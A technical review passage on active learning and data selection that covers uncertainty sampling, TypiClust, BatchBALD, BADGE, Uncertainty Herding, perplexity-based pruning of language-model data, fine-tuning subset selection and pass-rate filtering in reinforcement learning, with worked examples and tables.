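Suppose the original headline classifier starts with two labelled headlines, "Bank holds savings bond rate" ("financial", three money words) and "Bond makes a comeback" ("other", no money words). Neither contains a court word, so if every weight starts at zero, the weight on court words stays there. The boundary settles at 1.5 money words. A headline with one money word and five court words gets the same score as one with one money word and no court words. The original classifier gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.62.

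The confidence is arbitrary too. The classifier already fits both labels, and doubling the values of its parameters lowers the loss further. If *d* is 2(*m* − 1.5), the classifier gives a headline with one money word a 0.73 probability of being "other". Doubling the parameters raises that probability to 0.88 without any new labels.

Neural networks have far more parameters to fit, and researchers call their poor selections at this stage the cold-start problem. Unreliable scores do not seem to be the only cause, because accurate scores did not fix the problem in an experiment by Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022). In *Active Learning on a Budget*, they trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to choose images for new networks, which started with 10 labels and gained 10 more per round. Choosing the smallest margins did even worse than ordinary uncertainty sampling. They suggest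 that ordinary scores are so noisy at this stage that selection is almost random, which does less harm than accurately picking the hardest images.

### Opposite choices for small and large budgets

Hacohen and colleagues explain this with a model of two regions of data that a learner has to learn separately. A share *p* of the data lies in the easy region, where the error after *m* labels is *E*(*m*). In the hard region each label counts for only a fraction α of a label in the easy one, so the error there is *E*(α*m*). With *m*₁ labels in the easy region and *m*₂ in the hard one, the total error is

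*pE*(*m*₁) + (1 − *p*)*E*(α*m*₂).

Their example has *p* = 0.8, α = 0.1 and an error that falls exponentially. If *E*(*m*) is e^(−*m*/100), moving a tenth of the labels from one region to the other has these effects:

| Total labels | Error with random selection | More labels in the easy region | More labels in the hard region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.556 | **0.523** | 0.591 |
| 1,000 | 0.164 | 0.181 | **0.149** |

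With 100 labels, labeling more examples from the easy region, which holds most of the data, can still reduce error substantially. With 1,000, nearly all the remaining error is in the hard region. Labeling examples from the hard region becomes the better choice at about 470 labels. Hacohen and colleagues prove that such a switch occurs for a range of error curves, and their experiments with neural networks show the same pattern.

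A model with few labels cannot reliably tell which examples are easy, so their method, TypiClust, looks for typical examples instead:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled images to produce useful features.
2. Group the images into as many clusters as there will be labelled images after this round.
3. Take the largest clusters that contain no labelled image. From each, select the image with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

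With between one and ten labels per class in each round, TypiClust did much better than random selection on CIFAR and subsets of ImageNet, while the other active learning methods did no better than random. Picking random images from the clusters, or typical images without clustering, gave much smaller gains. With large labeling budgets, TypiClust did worse than the uncertainty-based methods.

### Easy and hard examples in dataset pruning

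The same switch appears when all the labels are already available. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a perceptron, a linear classifier, learning from labels assigned by another perceptron. They ranked the examples by their distance from the boundary of a briefly trained "probe" model, kept a fraction of them, and trained a new perceptron on that fraction.

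When there were few examples per parameter, keeping the examples nearest the decision boundary gave a higher error than keeping random ones, and keeping the farthest was better. When examples were plentiful, keeping the nearest was better. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, while hard ones add detail that a model can use only after it has learned the rough position. They found the same switch when they pruned CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained a ResNet-18. Earlier studies had probably missed it because they started with large datasets.

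With random examples, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice as many. With a perfect ranking of the examples, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number kept, but only if the kept fraction shrinks as the full dataset grows. If the fraction stays fixed, the error eventually goes back to falling at the slower rate.

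The ranking also has to be very accurate. If the probe's boundary is at an angle of 10° to the true one, the probe misclassifies 10/180 of these inputs, or 5.6%. Even with that accuracy of about 94%, keeping less than 24% of a very large dataset brings no further gain. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

On ImageNet, Sorscher and colleagues compared eight existing scores and found that only a few matched training on all the data, and only when they kept about 80% of it. Cho and colleagues later removed 30% without lowering accuracy. Selecting by any of the eight scores also made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues restored some of the balance in their experiments. A score that needs no labels, the distance from an image's features to the nearest cluster centre, did about as well as the best score that uses them.

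In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extend the theory to training labels from an imperfect model. They prove that, for a linear classifier with abundant data and a nearly perfect ranking, keeping hard examples is best if the labels are nearly perfect, and keeping easy ones is best otherwise. In simulations, discarding data beat training on all of it only when the data were plentiful and the labels were good. With few examples, training on everything was best even if every label was correct.

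In a test on ImageNet, researchers used one vision transformer both to label images and to rank them by difficulty. Keeping the easy images worked better when that network had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The larger training set improved both the labels and the ranking, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

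### More features than labels

Near-boundary examples can be the wrong choice even when the selector measures distance from the true boundary itself. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove this for logistic regression on data without label noise.

Each input has *d* features. The label is positive if the first feature is above zero and negative otherwise. The remaining *d* − 1 features are random noise unrelated to the label. The best classifier ignores them and makes no mistakes.

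When there are fewer labelled examples than features, a linear classifier can fit every label in many ways, including by relying on the noise. Logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters tends towards the solution with the widest gap between the classes. A simplified version of the argument shows how much weight that solution gives to the noise:

1. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles. A suitable combination of noise features can therefore push all *n* training examples to the correct side at once, by about √((*d* − 1)/*n*) per unit of weight.
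2. The useful feature pushes each example to the correct side by its distance from the true boundary. Call the average of these distances *M*.
3. The widest gap comes from dividing the weight in proportion to these two pushes. The ratio of noise weight to useful weight is then about √((*d* − 1)/*n*)/*M*.

Selecting examples near the boundary makes *M* small and so increases the weight on noise. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 100 labels:

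| Training examples | Average distance *M* | Noise weight divided by useful weight | Chance of misclassifying a new example at distance 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 2 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Near the true boundary | 0.2 | 15.8 | 45% |

In low dimensions, the noise features alone cannot separate the examples, so examples on either side of the boundary force the classifier to place the boundary correctly. In high dimensions, the classifier can separate the examples without learning much about the useful feature.

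The theorem assumes that *d* is much larger than the number of labels, that the pool is large, and that many examples lie near the boundary. The random starting set must make up less than some fixed share of the labels, which is under half. A second theorem covers selection by an estimated boundary, with all the later examples chosen at once. It adds conditions under which the first classifier is better than guessing. In simulations, choosing the later examples all at once did at least as well as retraining after every label.

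In a workshop version of the work, *Uniform versus uncertainty sampling*, Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022) tested logistic regression on 15 real datasets from fields such as finance, ecology and chemistry. They repeated each experiment with 100 random starting sets and tried labeling budgets up to a quarter of the number of features. On every dataset, random selection was more likely than uncertainty sampling to give the lower error for a substantial share of the budgets, usually the smallest ones. Uncertainty sampling's disadvantage was greatest on the datasets with the most features.

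They then removed the 25% or 50% of examples closest to an estimate of the true boundary. Uncertainty sampling improved greatly and beat random selection at many budgets, as the theory predicts. This is evidence for the mechanism, although removing examples this way requires labels for the whole pool.

These results are consistent with the large label savings that Mussmann and Liang measured, because Mussmann and Liang used a label budget at least ten times the number of features. Țifrea and colleagues also found that uncertainty sampling overtook random selection once there were enough labels. A low final error therefore predicts a saving only if the label budget is also large relative to the number of features.

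### Near-duplicates in a batch

Most deep-learning experiments select many examples before retraining, and the highest scores may all belong to the same kind of example. News agencies often send out several versions of a story, so a pool might contain these five headlines, with probabilities from the original classifier:

| Headline | *m* | *c* | Probability of "financial" | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
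| Judge opens trial of bank's bond trader | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | **0.69** |
| Trial of bank's bond trader opens before judge | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | **0.69** |
| Bank's bond trader on trial before judge | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | **0.69** |
| Bond king leaves Pimco | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
| Court ruling clears bond sale | 1 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

With a batch size of 3, entropy sampling selects the three versions of the trader story. All three have **x** = (2, 2, 1), so their labels give information about only one combination of the classifier's three parameters, 2*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ + *w*₃. One version of the trader story plus the last two headlines would give information about all three parameters, even though their total entropy is lower.

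#### BatchBALD

BALD has the same weakness because it scores each example separately. BatchBALD, a 2019 extension, scores the batch as a whole by how much its labels together would reveal about the parameters. It takes the entropy of the possible label combinations under the averaged predictions and subtracts their average entropy across the individual plausible models.

In the earlier example, half the plausible models give a headline a probability of 0.95 and the other half give it 0.05. The headline's BALD score is 0.49. A duplicate also scores 0.49, so adding the two scores gives 0.99. But the first label already shows which half of the models is probably right, so the joint score is 0.61 and the duplicate adds only 0.12.

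Suppose the models also disagree, independently, about an unrelated headline, with half giving 0.80 and half 0.20. Its BALD score is 0.19, all of which adds to the batch's score. BALD would choose the duplicate as its second example, while BatchBALD would choose the unrelated headline. The number of label combinations grows exponentially with batch size, from 100 for two ten-class examples to ten billion for ten, so large batches require an approximation.

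#### BADGE

BADGE, published in 2020, represents each example by the gradient of its loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The example has no label yet, so BADGE uses the predicted class as the label. An uncertain example has a long gradient, and two similar examples with similar predictions have nearly the same gradient.

BADGE then picks examples one at a time with a procedure called *k*-means++. The chance of picking an example is proportional to the squared distance between its gradient and the nearest gradient already in the batch. Suppose the batch already contains the first trader headline, with "financial" as its predicted class, and the pool also includes the savings-bond headline:

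| Candidate | Entropy | Squared distance | Chance of being next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either other version of the trader story | 0.69 | 0 | 0% |
| Court ruling clears bond sale | 0.48 | 3.73 | 45% |
| Bond king leaves Pimco | 0.58 | 2.59 | 31% |
| Bank holds savings bond rate | 0.13 | 2.05 | 25% |

The duplicates have no chance of being chosen. The savings-bond headline still has a fair chance, even though the classifier is sure of it, because its short gradient is far from the trader headline's long one. Once the batch contains one such example, others like it are unlikely to be chosen. But BADGE still computes its gradients from the current model, so they can be misleading when there are few labels.

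### Uncertainty Herding

TypiClust suits small budgets and margin suits large ones, but the user has to know which kind they have. *SelectAL*, the method in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023), tests this before choosing a strategy, but it needs many extra training runs. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) report in *Uncertainty Herding* that their attempts to reproduce *SelectAL* gave very inconsistent answers. Their alternative shifts gradually from one kind of selection to the other.

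#### What it maximises

The method starts from coverage, which measures how well the labelled examples represent the pool. The similarity between two examples is e^(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between their features and σ is a radius. The features come from a network trained without labels. For each example in the pool, the method finds its similarity to the closest labelled example and multiplies this by its uncertainty *U*. The average over the pool is the "uncertainty coverage":

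average of *U*(*x*) × (greatest similarity between *x* and any labelled example).

Labelling an example is therefore worthwhile if it resembles many uncertain examples that no earlier label covers. Suppose a pool has 3 near-identical trader headlines with *U* = 1 and 10 near-identical bail headlines with *U* = 0.4, and the two groups have nothing in common. Before dividing by the size of the pool, the first label adds the following amount:

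| Setting | Trader headline | Bail headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal uncertainty (*U* = 1), wide radius | 3 | **10** |
| Actual uncertainty, wide radius | 3 | **4** |
| Actual uncertainty, radius near zero | **1** | 0.4 |

If all the examples are equally uncertain, only the size of the group matters, and the method becomes an earlier one called MaxHerding. If the radius is near zero, each example covers only itself, and the method becomes ordinary uncertainty sampling. In the middle row, the method would choose a bail headline to label first and a trader headline second, after which another headline from either group would add almost nothing.

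#### How it adapts to the budget

Each round has three steps:

1. Train a model on part of the labelled set, and use the rest to find the temperature that best calibrates its probabilities. A model with few labels predicts badly, so the chosen temperature is usually high. This makes the uncertainties nearly equal. As the model improves, the temperature falls and the uncertainties spread out.
2. Set the radius to the smallest distance between any two labelled examples. This distance shrinks as labels accumulate.
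3. Add the example that increases uncertainty coverage the most, update the coverage, and repeat until the batch is full.

The temperature matters here even with two classes, because the method adds uncertainties together instead of only ranking them.

Choosing one example at a time is not always optimal, but Bae and colleagues prove that it achieves at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible coverage, minus a term for estimating coverage from a finite pool. This guarantee does not directly apply to accuracy.

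#### Results at small and large budgets

The table gives the average difference in accuracy from random selection, in percentage points:

| Budget | Dataset | Margin | BADGE | TypiClust | MaxHerding | Uncertainty Herding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | CIFAR-10 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 3.7 | 5.0 | **5.5** |
| Small | CIFAR-100 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 | **5.5** |
| Small | Tiny ImageNet | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | **3.1** |
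| Small | DomainNet | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6.2 | **7.4** |
| Small | ImageNet | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10.6 | **11.2** |
| Large | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 2.2 | −0.8 | 0.1 | **3.0** |
| Large | CIFAR-100 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −2.2 | **2.1** |
| Large | Tiny ImageNet | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −1.5 | **0.8** |
| Large | DomainNet | 1.5 | 1.8 | −3.2 | 1.0 | **2.3** |
| Large | ImageNet | 0.9 | 1.0 | −9.9 | −1.2 | **2.0** |

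Bae and colleagues divided the budgets into small, medium and large by hand, and they describe small budgets as those where coverage-based methods win. The switch between margin and TypiClust is therefore partly a result of how they divided the budgets. Uncertainty Herding's lead in every row does not depend on this division. At medium budgets, it beat random selection by 3.7 to 7.8 points, while margin was slightly behind random.

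Margin beat random selection even at small budgets on DomainNet and ImageNet. The networks in those experiments started from pretrained weights or used fixed pretrained features, which may have made their early scores more useful. The CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet networks started from random weights.

Selecting for diversity alone can give worse results than random selection. Core-Set, which repeatedly selects the example farthest from all the labelled ones, did worse than random selection on every dataset and at every budget tested, by as much as 13 points. The farthest examples are diverse but often unlike anything else in the pool.

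The result depends on adapting the temperature and radius. When both were fixed on CIFAR-10, Uncertainty Herding did slightly worse than MaxHerding at small budgets and worse than margin sampling at large ones. The choice of uncertainty formula made little difference.

### How far to trust the benchmarks

Many of these gains are only one or two points, and changing the training set-up can make a bigger difference. Ji, Kaestner and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness is the Root of All Evil*, cite a finding that randomly altering the training images raised BADGE's final accuracy by ten points.

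They compared seven selection methods with random selection on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, usually starting with 1,000 random labels and adding 2,000 per round. After each round, they tested every pair of methods for a significant difference over three runs. A method's penalty is the average share of rounds in which another method significantly beat it, so lower is better. Changing only the graphics processor, with the same random seeds and exactly repeatable arithmetic, gave these penalties:

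| Method | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA RTX 3090 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BADGE | **0.08** | 0.26 |
| BALD | 0.10 | **0.12** |

BADGE ranked just ahead of BALD on one processor and well behind it on the other. Allowing the small arithmetic variations normal on graphics processors also changed the order. BADGE and entropy had penalties of 0.04 and 0.03 with these variations, compared with 0.26 and 0.07 without them. Changing the starting set or the initial weights reordered other methods.

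Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. The tests used a 90% confidence level, so even if two methods were equally good, each would appear to beat the other about 5% of the time. The gap between penalties of 0.01 and 0.04 could easily be due to chance. The gap between BADGE's two penalties is less likely to be due to chance, but there were only three runs.

The best method also depended on batch size. On CIFAR-10, BALD did best with batches of 1,000, but with batches of 4,000 its penalty was 0.21 and entropy's was zero. Near-duplicates could explain this if they affected BALD more than entropy, but the experiment did not check for them. Least confidence and BADGE tied for the best record across all the datasets and batch sizes.

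Random selection had the worst penalty on the A100, at 0.67, so the unstable rankings do not mean that non-random selection was useless. These experiments used up to 25,000 labels, half of CIFAR-10's training set, and uncertainty sampling should do well with that many. They provide little evidence about budgets of a few hundred labels.

According to Ji and colleagues, two studies disagree about whether batch size affects results. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (Munjal, Hayat and colleagues, 2020) found that it did, while *Effective Evaluation of Deep Active Learning on Image Classification Tasks* (Beck, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) found that it hardly mattered. Ji and colleagues recommend testing several batch sizes and datasets, giving every method the same seeds and hardware, and continuing from the previous round's weights to reduce random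 variation. Bae and colleagues restarted the network in every round, so the two groups' results are not directly comparable.

Selection can itself add to the variation between runs. *Limitations of Active Learning With Deep Transformer Language Models* reports that selected examples can be informative and still make training less stable.

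## Scoring text and reasoning problems for language models

A language model makes a prediction for every token (a word or part of a word) in a text, while the classifiers so far make one per example. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and its classes are the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. To score a whole text, a selector has to combine all these predictions into one number.

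### Perplexity

The usual method is to average the cross-entropy over the tokens. The recorded label at each position is simply the token that comes next, so plain text needs no annotator. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average. If each word of a headline is one token, a model might score it as follows:

| Word | Probability | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| denies | 0.05 | 3.00 |
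| bond | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| to | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| suspect | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The average negative log-probability per token is 2.44, so the perplexity is 11.5. A model that spread its probability evenly over 11.5 tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. Averaging the entropy of each prediction instead gives a score that doesn't depend on which token came next.

High perplexity can mean that the model has something to learn from a text, but other properties raise it too:

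- **Short length.** The first few tokens are hard to predict because they have little context. If the first five tokens have an average loss of 4 and all later ones a loss of 2, a 10-token text has a perplexity of 20 and a 500-token text has one of 7.5. Adding up the losses instead of averaging them would favour long texts.
- **Rare wording.** If all ten tokens of a text have a probability of 0.25, its perplexity is 4. Replacing one of them with an unusual surname that has a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 8.7, although the surname may never come up again.
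- **Many equally good phrasings.** A model that knows a judge refused bail may still split its probability evenly among "denied", "refused", "rejected" and "declined". Whichever word the text uses, the loss is 1.39. A model that has no idea whether the verdict was "guilty" or "innocent" has a loss of only 0.69 on that word.

Short texts also have noisier averages, so they appear more often at both ends of a ranking. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025), in *Train on Validation (ToV)*, found that their token-averaged scores favoured short examples for this reason. Their scores measure how much an example's loss changes after a little training on the target task. They sorted the examples into ten groups by length and took the same number of highest-scoring examples from each.

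### Pruning pre-training data

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training a language model, usually on text from the web. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) used perplexity to prune 7.6 billion tokens of web text that had already passed basic quality filters. They scored the text with a separate "reference" model, kept the part with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, and trained a new model with 124 million parameters on it.

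Keeping the examples with middling scores worked best, and keeping those with the lowest scores worked worst. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle half lowered test perplexity by 0.97% compared with training on everything, and training on the middle 30% lowered it by 0.80%. EL2N did about as well as random pruning, and averaging it over ten reference models did not improve its best result.

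Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexed by Perplexity*, found that the best range depends on the dataset. They used a reference model with only 125 million parameters to prune two collections. The Pile draws on 22 sources, including books, code and scientific papers, and about 16% of it is general web text. Dolma is 81% web text. The table gives the average score on 33 question-answering tasks for models with a billion parameters, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100:

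| Text kept | The Pile | Dolma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 13.7 | 13.8 |
| Half with the lowest perplexity | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Middle half | 13.5 | **15.4** |
| Half with the highest perplexity | **15.6** | 14.5 |

The rule that was best for Dolma did slightly worse than no pruning on the Pile, possibly because perplexity partly depends on where a text came from. Keeping the high-perplexity half of the Pile nearly doubled the share of its two main web sources and cut the shares of code and of two collections of scientific papers to a third or less of their original size. Some of the gain from pruning may therefore come from a different mix of sources. For a model with 3 billion parameters, pruning the Pile raised the average score from 18.6 to 20.7 but lowered the score for symbolic problem solving from 4.9 to 2.9, which may also be due to the change in mix.

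The two studies also measured success differently. Marion and colleagues mainly used perplexity on test text from the same source as the training data. The best pruning rule for the Pile would have looked harmful by that measure, because it raised test perplexity from 7.8 to 8.5, even though it improved the model's answers to questions. A pruned dataset no longer resembles the test text, so test perplexity is biased towards unpruned data.

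A later test was less favourable to perplexity. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, chose 2.6% of the documents in ClimbMix, a 400-billion-token collection that its makers had already filtered and rebalanced. They followed Ankner and colleagues' advice for filtered data and kept documents of middling perplexity. At all five model sizes, from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this gave a higher loss on held-out text than random selection. That measure favours random selection, but the models trained on the perplexity-filtered documents also scored lower on downstream tasks at four of the five sizes. ClimbMix may already have been so clean that filtering by perplexity had little left to remove.

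Meng and colleagues also had AI agents write and test 1,200 selection programs. Of the two best programs, one filled a third of the budget with random documents and the other filled half. Both used perplexity as only one of several features for choosing the rest. Even these programs were not consistently better than random selection at the larger sizes.

### Coverage and difficulty in fine-tuning

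Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with model answers. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested whether choosing the hardest examples helps at this stage. They fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on three sets of multiple-choice questions, keeping between 1% and 75% of the data. They compared random selection with five scores:

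- the perplexity of the example
- low confidence, where confidence is the inverse of the answer's perplexity, averaged over the epochs of an earlier training run
- the variability of that confidence from epoch to epoch
- how much the gradients of the answer's logits vary during training
- how little the question helps the model predict the answer, compared with a model that sees a blank question

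Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best. No difficulty score did well on all three datasets. Variability was among the best on one, and gradient variance beat the other difficulty scores on the remaining two.

To find out why, Pandia and colleagues measured how well each selected subset covered the full dataset:

1. Represent each example by the language model's internal features, and group the examples into clusters.
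2. Find the share of examples in each cluster, for the full dataset (*P*) and for the subset (*Q*).
3. Average the two sets of shares to get *M*, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is half the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *M* plus half that of *Q* from *M*.

The divergence is zero when each cluster has the same share of the subset as of the full data, and it can be at most 0.69. If the full data split evenly between two clusters and the subset splits 90 to 10, it is 0.10. Random subsets had the lowest divergence on every dataset. Across methods and subset sizes, the rank correlation between divergence and accuracy was between −0.71 and −0.90.

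These correlations are weaker evidence for coverage than they appear. Larger subsets both cover the data better and train better models, so some correlation would appear even if coverage had no effect. Pandia and colleagues tested coverage more directly by selecting for it alone. They divided the data into as many clusters as they wanted examples and drew one example at random from each. This matched random selection on the three question sets and only occasionally beat it. Taking the most difficult example from each cluster, as measured by perplexity, brought no gain and sometimes did worse with small subsets.

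They expected coverage to matter more for varied data, and tested this on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of instructions. The table gives accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH) and programming (HumanEval):

| Selection | MMLU, 1% kept | 25% | BBH, 1% kept | 25% | HumanEval, 1% kept | 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest perplexity | 61.6% | 61.7% | 11.5% | 48.3% | 6.5% | 31.4% |
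| Most variable | 61.6% | 61.9% | 7.5% | 47.9% | 14.9% | 30.6% |
| Random | 60.9% | 61.7% | 47.4% | 48.2% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Coverage | 61.6% | 62.6% | 48.6% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 40.2% |
| All the data | 62.2% | 62.2% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 45.9% | 45.9% |

The collapse of the difficulty scores on reasoning and programming with 1% of the data is far too large to be noise. The evidence that coverage beats random selection is weaker. Most of the gaps between them are about a point, and with 5% of the data, random selection beat coverage on programming, 36.5% to 31.8%. *ICLHerd* (2026) also describes random selection as a strong baseline for language models.

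Perplexity can work better when it is computed only on the part of an example that matters. In *PPL-Factory*, Zhang and Gross (2026) scored mathematics problems with written solutions. They averaged the loss separately over the reasoning steps and the final answer, put both on a common scale, and added them, giving the answer half as much weight. For small budgets, they drew examples at random from a medium-difficulty pool twice as large as they needed. Models trained on 10% of the data beat models trained on all of it by 0.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and by 4.8 points on the harder MATH. Zhang and Gross avoided the extremes and added randomness partly to keep the subset representative, so their result does not contradict that of Pandia and colleagues, who selected the hardest examples.

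### Choosing test questions

Entropy has also been used to choose questions for testing a language model. Active testing estimates a model's average score on a large pool of questions by grading only a few of its answers. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first had a smaller "surrogate" model answer every question. They then favoured questions where the surrogate's token-averaged entropy was high, and corrected for the uneven selection with the importance weights for pools described earlier. The resulting estimates were no more accurate than those from questions chosen uniformly at random. The experiment involved no training, so it does not show whether entropy would choose good training examples.

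Liu and colleagues examined two explanations. The first is that token entropy is a poor signal of uncertainty. It rises when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, and because current models are overconfident, most of their entropies fall in a narrow, low range. To fix the phrasing problem, Liu and colleagues used semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups. If six of ten answers say that the judge denied bail and four say that the judge granted it, the semantic entropy is 0.67. If all ten say the same thing in different words, it is zero.

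Semantic entropy with the same weights also failed to beat uniform sampling, which points to the second explanation, that the estimator is the problem. Even with a better entropy score, the surrogate can be confident about a question that is hard for the larger model. That question then has a small chance of selection and therefore a very large weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

Liu and colleagues then replaced the weights. They divided the questions into five groups by semantic entropy and graded a larger share of the answers in groups where the surrogate's answers disagreed, choosing which answers to grade at random within each group. With 70 graded answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. Semantic entropy had failed with the weighted estimator, so the weights were a large part of the problem. The comparison does not show how much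 the flaws of token entropy contributed.

### Pass rates in reinforcement learning

A computer can often check whether an answer to a mathematics or programming problem is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these checks to train a model. The model attempts a problem several times, with a reward of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. Training then makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

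The natural measure of a problem's difficulty is the pass rate *p*, the chance that one attempt succeeds. It corresponds to a classifier's class probability. The reward's variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* = 0.5. The same factor measures how informative a label is in logistic regression.

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the problem provides no gradient. The chance that *G* attempts include both a success and a failure is 1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*:

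| Pass rate | Variance of the reward | Chance of a mixed result in 8 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 0.20 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 34% |

*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) notes that practitioners routinely discard problems that a model always or never solves. It compares these problems to exam questions that everyone or no one gets right, which do not help tell students apart.

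This also means that a wrong label no longer tends to produce a long gradient. If the recorded answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, the model will usually fail every attempt, and it will learn nothing from the problem under GRPO. The error does harm mainly when the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer.

### Sampling error in pass rates

A classifier computes its probabilities directly, but a language model's pass rate on a problem has to be estimated from a limited number of attempts. Many problems that seem impossible for the model are therefore ones it can occasionally solve. If its true pass rate on a problem is 0.05, the chance that it fails all of 32 attempts is 0.95³², or about 19%. The chance is 66% with 8 attempts and 81% with 4.

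*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* examined an earlier claim that some problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model improves very little on them during training even though it occasionally solves them. The study trained a half-billion-parameter model five times on 1,023 mathematics problems and called a problem difficult if its measured pass rate was at most 0.1. It compared sets of difficult problems by their Jaccard similarity, the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

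The sets of difficult problems from separate training runs had a similarity of 0.751. Evaluating one checkpoint twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, produced sets with a similarity of only 0.798, so most of the apparent difference between runs was sampling error. For classifiers, differences between runs came mainly from training itself.

The study also modelled how the agreement between two evaluations depends on the number of attempts. If the two sets are the same size, their similarity also gives the share of problems they have in common:

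| Attempts per problem | Predicted similarity | Share of problems in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.63 | 77% |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84% |
| 40 | 0.81 | 90% |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93% |
| 242 | 0.90 | 95% |

Two measurements were slightly higher than predicted beforehand but fell within the stated ranges. For 40 attempts, the prediction was 0.81 and the measurement 0.85. The figure for 242 attempts extrapolates beyond the data. All the figures depend on how many problems lie near the threshold, so another model or dataset would need different numbers of attempts.

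The result also depends on how a study combines its measurements. A single estimate from 128 attempts gave a similarity of 0.877. Splitting the attempts into four blocks of 32, and calling a problem difficult only if all four blocks agreed, gave 0.791. Requiring agreement favours problems with pass rates close to zero, because only those reliably fall below the threshold in all four blocks.

The original claim used a rule of this kind and then excluded problems that had earned no reward during training. In a later test with 128 attempts, the model solved 116 of the 218 excluded problems at least once. Changing only how the rule combined the five runs raised the number of "unlearnable" problems from 74 to 228. The model did improve on these problems with training, at about a third of the rate for the comparison group. It therefore learned some problems slowly in this experiment, but it is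 hard to say exactly which ones.

Training can still work when difficulty labels are unreliable. The study compared a selection rule that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal with one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, but the experiment was too small to detect differences of that size reliably.

### Filtering by pass rate

Many recent training pipelines filter problems with far fewer attempts than these figures suggest. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, makes eight attempts at each task and keeps those with measured pass rates between 0.1 and 0.8, which means one to six successes. A task with a true pass rate of 0.05 is discarded about two-thirds of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 0.8 about half the time.

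*CircuitLens* (2026) used four attempts per problem to build a "hard" subset to compare with its own method. Four attempts allow only five possible pass rates, so every problem in the subset had exactly one success. A problem with a true pass rate of 0.05 gets that result 17% of the time, and one with a pass rate of 0.5 gets it 25% of the time. Even this coarse measurement took 65,912 attempts before training began.

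The choice of range seems to matter less than the theory might suggest. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained the same model on three ranges of pass rate. A language model graded its answers against written criteria, so these rewards are less objective than a computer check. The table gives the scores on three benchmarks:

| Pass rates kept | Examples | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench (law) |
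| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | – | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | **71.2** | **39.5** | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | **42.9** |

Training on each of the three ranges improved the starting model, and no range was best on every benchmark. The hardest range did worst on two of the three benchmarks, but it also had fewer than half as many examples, so difficulty may not be the cause.

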